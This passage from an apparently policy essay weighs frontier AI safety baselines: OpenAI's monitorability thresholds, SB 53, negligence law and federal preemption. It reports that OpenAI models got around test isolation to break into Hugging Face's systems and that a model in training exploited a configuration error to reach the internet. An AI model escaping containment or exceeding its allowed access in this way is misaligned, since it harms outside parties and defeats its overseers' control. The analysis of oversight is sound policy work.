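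Uncertainty leads some people to look for measures that would be worthwhile even if the worst fears prove wrong. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, propose steps for the US government to prepare for AI that automates AI research. They accepted a policy only if it met five conditions. It had to:

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm
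- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse

The first condition is a moral one, unlike a bare appeal to size or common practice. The third, that a policy be low-cost, is more doubtful as a way to choose what matters most. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. One policy costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the danger is real, so its expected gain is $1 billion. Another costs $30 billion and would prevent $500 billion, so its expected gain is $20 billion. The third condition admits the first policy and rejects the second. Fist and colleagues have a fair reply, that they aren't sure the benefits of slowing AI down would outweigh the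 drawbacks and that governments may regulate badly. This supports starting with the cheap policies, but not the conclusion that the expensive ones matter less, which Fist and colleagues don't draw. They would also have the government decide in advance at what point automated research becomes dangerous, and then give companies incentives to move resources to safer work.

### Rules for the whole industry

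A developer that takes precautions alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a joint standards body, and OpenAI has proposed common checks for every frontier developer. In September 2026 OpenAI said that standards could provide "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI was especially worried about AI systems that develop their own successors with no human in charge, because they might advance faster than people could supervise them.

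According to Business Standard, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a system in which companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and review could later become compulsory. Reviewers would test for cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get around safety limits, and would update the tests every quarter. The system would cover models from any country, whether or not their weights are public, but not the less advanced models of startups and universities.

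The tests are based on the hazard criterion, and the exemption is based on a mixture of capability and size. A review 30 days before release can stop a dangerous product from reaching the public, but it comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or inside the company. AISI thought that risks had shifted toward training and internal use, and the incidents of 2026 support that view.

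OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, is an attempt to act earlier. Its first principle is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, can surpass people, and that these limits can rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the proposal builds on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called a week earlier for shared measures of progress and for agreement on how much monitoring must improve before each step.

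OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors score lower. Perplexity is a better basis for thresholds than the number of calculations used in training, because it measures what the training achieved.

Perplexity measures general ability, not danger. Two models could have the same perplexity on ordinary text even if only one was trained on detailed virus research. This may be why OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Regulators can use it, like computing power, to decide when to examine a model closely, but neither measure shows whether the model is dangerous.

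For the first threshold, OpenAI wants developers to show that they can monitor their models. This criterion has one of the strongest claims to moral priority in these baselines. Developers who can't tell what a model is doing will struggle to know whether their other safeguards work, and if the model is powerful enough, they may not be able to correct a mistake later. Both reasons hold even though monitoring is difficult and getting harder. But monitoring doesn't come before everything else, because cutting a model off from the internet can protect people even if nobody can follow its reasoning, and monitoring is useless if no one acts on the results.

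OpenAI also says that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Taken literally, this gives human control lexical priority, because no cure or discovery could make up for losing it. The principle then faces Huemer's problem of risk, because any superintelligence would have some chance of escaping control. It must either forbid all superintelligence or set a limit on the acceptable chance. OpenAI's demand for "sufficient" safeguards suggests a limit, and the company concedes that applying the standards will take judgement. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

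The most important of those details may be what happens if a rival refuses. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, which shared rules would spare careful companies. If every developer pauses at the same threshold, none of them wins customers by skipping the pause. This would also remove the main reason for exceptions like the one in Anthropic's old policy, but one large developer outside the agreement would bring that reason back. OpenAI's statement about never giving up control contains no exception for that case, while its 2025 framework allowed it to relax some safeguards when a rival did. The two can be consistent if the exception covers only dangers that a rival's model has already created, but they conflict if OpenAI would build an uncontrollable system because another developer was about to.

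Agreements between competitors can also reduce competition. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Whatever the courts decide, three large companies that write the rules for an industry could easily choose requirements that they already meet and that smaller rivals can't afford. A promise among developers gives each of them a reason to keep its word to the others, but the public has reason to accept it as a safety standard only if the agreed measures prevent serious harm.

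| Baseline | Criterion | Moral reason it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's minimal standard | Defences already in wide use | Little: leaving out an easy precaution is harder to excuse |
| Company frameworks | How dangerous the model's capabilities are | Strong: severe and sometimes irreversible harm, for the hazards listed |
| EU AI Act | Computing power used in training | None directly: a filter for finding models likely to be dangerous |
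| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Size, measured by computing power used in training and by the developer's revenue | Fair sharing of compliance costs, but no measure of danger |
| AISI's urgent practices | Cost of delay | A reason to start early, and a stronger one if the chance may not return |
| Ten practices from US agencies | Lessons from incidents and existing cybersecurity | Preventing harm of a kind that has already happened |
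| Hassabis's review before release | Hazard, for frontier models | Severity, but too late for harm during development |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Perplexity and other tests, then monitorability | Strong for monitorability, because other safeguards depend on it |
| Joint standards body | Agreement among companies | Keeping a promise, as long as the others keep it too |

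## What happens after a minimum is adopted

A firm minimum could make AI less safe if developers treat it as all they need to do, although its supporters expect it to make AI safer. A company that does more than the rules require pays for the extra work, and customers who only check for compliance won't reward it. Its safety staff may also struggle to get money for a new monitor once the lawyers have confirmed that the existing filter meets the requirement.

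A minimum forces the most careless companies to improve and makes it harder for them to undercut the careful ones. It may also free engineers to work on harder problems, such as monitoring, because they no longer have to argue for a filter every year.

Both effects can occur together. In a hypothetical group of ten developers, each developer's model would do one unit of harm without safeguards. Five developers prevent 60% of that harm and five prevent 95%, so 2.25 units remain. A regulator then requires everyone to prevent at least 80%. The remaining harm falls to 1.25 units if the more careful developers carry on as before, and to 2 units if they all drop to 80%. But if only three of the ten had been preventing 60% and the other seven 95%, just 1.55 units would have remained before the rule, and the same drop to 80% would raise the total to 2.

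### Nursing homes and workplaces

Researchers have measured the effects of some older safety minimums. *Intended and unintended consequences of minimum staffing standards for nursing homes* (Chen and Grabowski, 2015) tracked staffing and quality at individual homes as California and Ohio changed the minimum hours of nursing they required for each resident. The standards raised nursing hours by 5% on average. Inspectors also cited homes for fewer severe failings, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. Some well-staffed homes may have cut nursing hours, but any cuts were smaller than the increases elsewhere.

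However, an hour from a nurse's aide counted the same as an hour from a professional nurse, and staff who didn't provide direct care didn't count at all. Homes shifted towards aides and employed fewer of the uncounted staff. This partly supports the worry about minimums, because homes moved resources towards what the rules measured and away from other work. Similarly, if an AI regulator counts filters, developers might add more of them and employ fewer people to investigate what gets past them.

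Enforcement can also make a minimum more effective. California's workplace safety agency chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which created a natural experiment. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Both groups had to follow the same safety rules, so the study measures the effect of adding inspections to a minimum, not the effect of the minimum alone.

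Frontier AI developers may respond differently, because there are only a few of them, they compete fiercely, and their technology changes much faster than nursing does. Still, anyone designing a baseline for them has reason to worry about what it doesn't count and who will check that developers meet it.

### How AI companies kept their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies began making voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, using the companies' public disclosures. The average company scored a little over half overall, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies scored highest on watermarking and lowest on securing model weights, a finding that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite in a November update to the *International AI Safety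 Report*. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

This pattern fits three explanations, so it doesn't show which is right. Companies may simply keep the promises that are easy to keep, since adding a label to a generated image takes some software, while protecting model weights is much harder. They may also favour labels because they get more public credit for a measure that customers can see. Or a company might guard its weights well but not publish how it does so, and then get a low score in a study based on public disclosures.

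Keeping a promise does not guarantee much protection either. Bengio and colleagues point out, for example, that people can remove or forge the marks on AI-made content with fairly simple techniques.

### What safety frameworks promise

Published safety frameworks are a better test of whether ease explains companies' behaviour. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The paper also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best commitment in the group on every criterion.

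| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: what the company does about risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: how it finds risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: how it measures and judges them | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The typical company did about as badly on governance as on everything else, even though governance should be the easiest area, since companies can copy other industries. Appointing a senior executive to take charge of risk requires no new science, yet the median score for having one was zero. Ease may help to explain the high ceiling for governance, but it can't explain why so few companies come near it. Companies may be reluctant to make promises that restrict their managers, even when those promises would be easy to keep. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider"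 or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

The ceiling is three times the median, so a baseline based on typical practice would require far less than companies have shown they can promise. One company might find it hard to adopt every best practice at once, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap. Companies also scored lowest in important areas. Most scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

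Several frameworks measure a company's risk against what its competitors are doing. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, since one careless company can give all the others an excuse to lower theirs. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.

The scores measure documents rather than behaviour, so a company could ignore an excellent framework or do more than a poor one requires. The assessors also had to use their own judgement, and they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

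### How OpenAI raised its baseline

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company had stronger safeguards than the ones it was using. The models were taking internal tests of their hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. The tests therefore depended heavily on isolation, which the models got around.

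The company was already monitoring many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that adding the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

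People missed warnings as well. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool alerted the company on 27 June. More monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on the alerts.

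OpenAI then required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning runs in which its more capable models use tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and in August its largest planned run was still on hold.

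These requirements are expensive. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so a developer spending $100 million on that computing would pay about $20 million more. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases", but said they gave it greater confidence to proceed safely.

The incident was only one reason for the change. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. The company had also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities.

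OpenAI's decision shows that a company will sometimes go well beyond what the law requires, though OpenAI did so only after its models had harmed another company. The higher baseline also didn't make isolation reliable. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

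### California's first year under SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, had been in force for six months when the Hugging Face break-in happened, but state officials said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law generally treats loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. That is a serious weakness in a law meant to provide early warning, because officials may learn the most from incidents in which nobody has yet been hurt.

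In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since companies must disclose their safety practices and the government can check those disclosures. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that a Stanford group had found only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents. The transparency scores the group gave companies had also fallen over the previous year.

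So far, outsiders have done much of the checking. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI's legally required framework promised to rate each new model's risk from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI had published no such ratings for its major releases since May, and had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the law.

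OpenAI's two frameworks complicate the worry that a legal minimum becomes the most a company does. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet specific legal duties, but says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI did extra work in some areas and still fell short of the minimum in another, so a company can do more than the law requires overall without meeting every requirement.

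SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Each violation of its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million. A company that promises to rate four risks can break the law by rating three, and would be much safer from prosecution if it promised only to "consider" them. Each fine is small for a large developer, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for one that earns $500 million, but a public accusation may cost more.

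Before the law took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that it provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction. An outsider can notice that a rating is missing from a public document, but can't easily tell whether a company tested its model properly. California's randomly chosen workplace inspections suggest that regular checks could make a real difference.

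Nobody can yet say whether SB 53 has reduced harm. The state doesn't have to publish its first summaries of incident reports until 2027, according to the security company ObjectSecurity, and those summaries will be anonymous. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean more incidents or more honest reporting by companies.

The minimum has changed, however. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that auditors will have to register with the state and meet rules on independence, but that developers still don't have to hire one. Soon afterward, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the existing safety laws.

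Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has also asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and testing. OpenAI had already adopted much of this monitoring, so a legal requirement would impose similar costs on its rivals. That gives OpenAI a commercial interest in the change, but a minimum is supposed to apply to every company.

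### Compliance and negligence

A developer that obeys every safety statute can still lose a lawsuit for negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. American courts usually treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but not as proof. Legislators set minimums for ordinary conditions and can't foresee every danger. A driver who stays just under the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly.

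Courts take a similar view of common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio that could receive weather warnings, and most tug owners didn't supply one. A federal appeals court still held the owners responsible, because a suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Hand thought a statute on ships' radios was irrelevant because it concerned transmitters for calling for help.

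The case was about custom, so it doesn't directly settle the legal effect of obeying a statute, but the reasoning is similar. Suppose a developer runs dangerous tests without monitoring, and a model attacks a hospital's computers. The developer might point out that no statute required a monitor. The hospital could reply that monitors were available at a reasonable price and that the OpenAI incident had shown why they were needed. The hospital would also have to prove that a monitor would probably have prevented the damage.

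California officials have described developers' responsibilities in similarly broad terms. Cal OES, the state's emergency office, says in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* that safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to foreseeable risks. Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI, even though the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes him saying that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing.

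Negligence law therefore gives companies a reason to go beyond the minimum, but developers may not know how much care is enough until a court decides, usually after someone has been harmed. Negligence law is also poor protection against an engineered pandemic, which could do more damage than any company could pay for. One of California's new laws offers companies more certainty by allowing an audit to help reduce their liability. This will encourage better safety if the audits are demanding, but a lenient audit could protect a careless company.

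### A national minimum or a national maximum

Congress could decide whether states may keep raising their requirements. A national minimum, or "floor", would let them demand more than federal law does, while a national maximum, or "ceiling", would not. For example, if federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline only under a floor.

A federal standard can also affect negligence claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car was defective because it had no driver's airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several safety devices. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a patient to sue a drug company over a warning label that federal regulators had approved. Whether complying with a federal standard protects an AI developer from such claims could therefore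 depend on whether Congress meant the standard to be a minimum or a settled compromise.

The main argument for a ceiling is consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that differing state laws are especially hard on small businesses and can conflict, for instance when one requires age checks and another restricts the personal data that companies need for them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's assumptions.

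Consistency is a reason to have a single standard, but that standard does not have to be weak. Congress could apply the strictest state rule nationwide. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs a privacy organisation, made a similar proposal at a debate on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal to restrict state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". His objection is strong because a mistake in a national maximum would apply in every state until Congress corrected it, while under a national minimum a single state could act on a newly discovered danger.

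In early December 2026, no federal statute set a general minimum or maximum for frontier AI safety. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that the main attempts to override those laws have been this order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The heads of several large AI companies have also signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

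The leading bill in the House has moved from a ceiling on state AI rules towards a floor. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a revised version that would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what form their work on AI will take.

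Even with a floor, someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". Suppose federal law required a full technical report within 15 days, while a state wanted to require a one-page notice within 72 hours instead. The notice would be more useful to people whose systems are still under attack, but the report would do more to help other developers avoid the same mistake.
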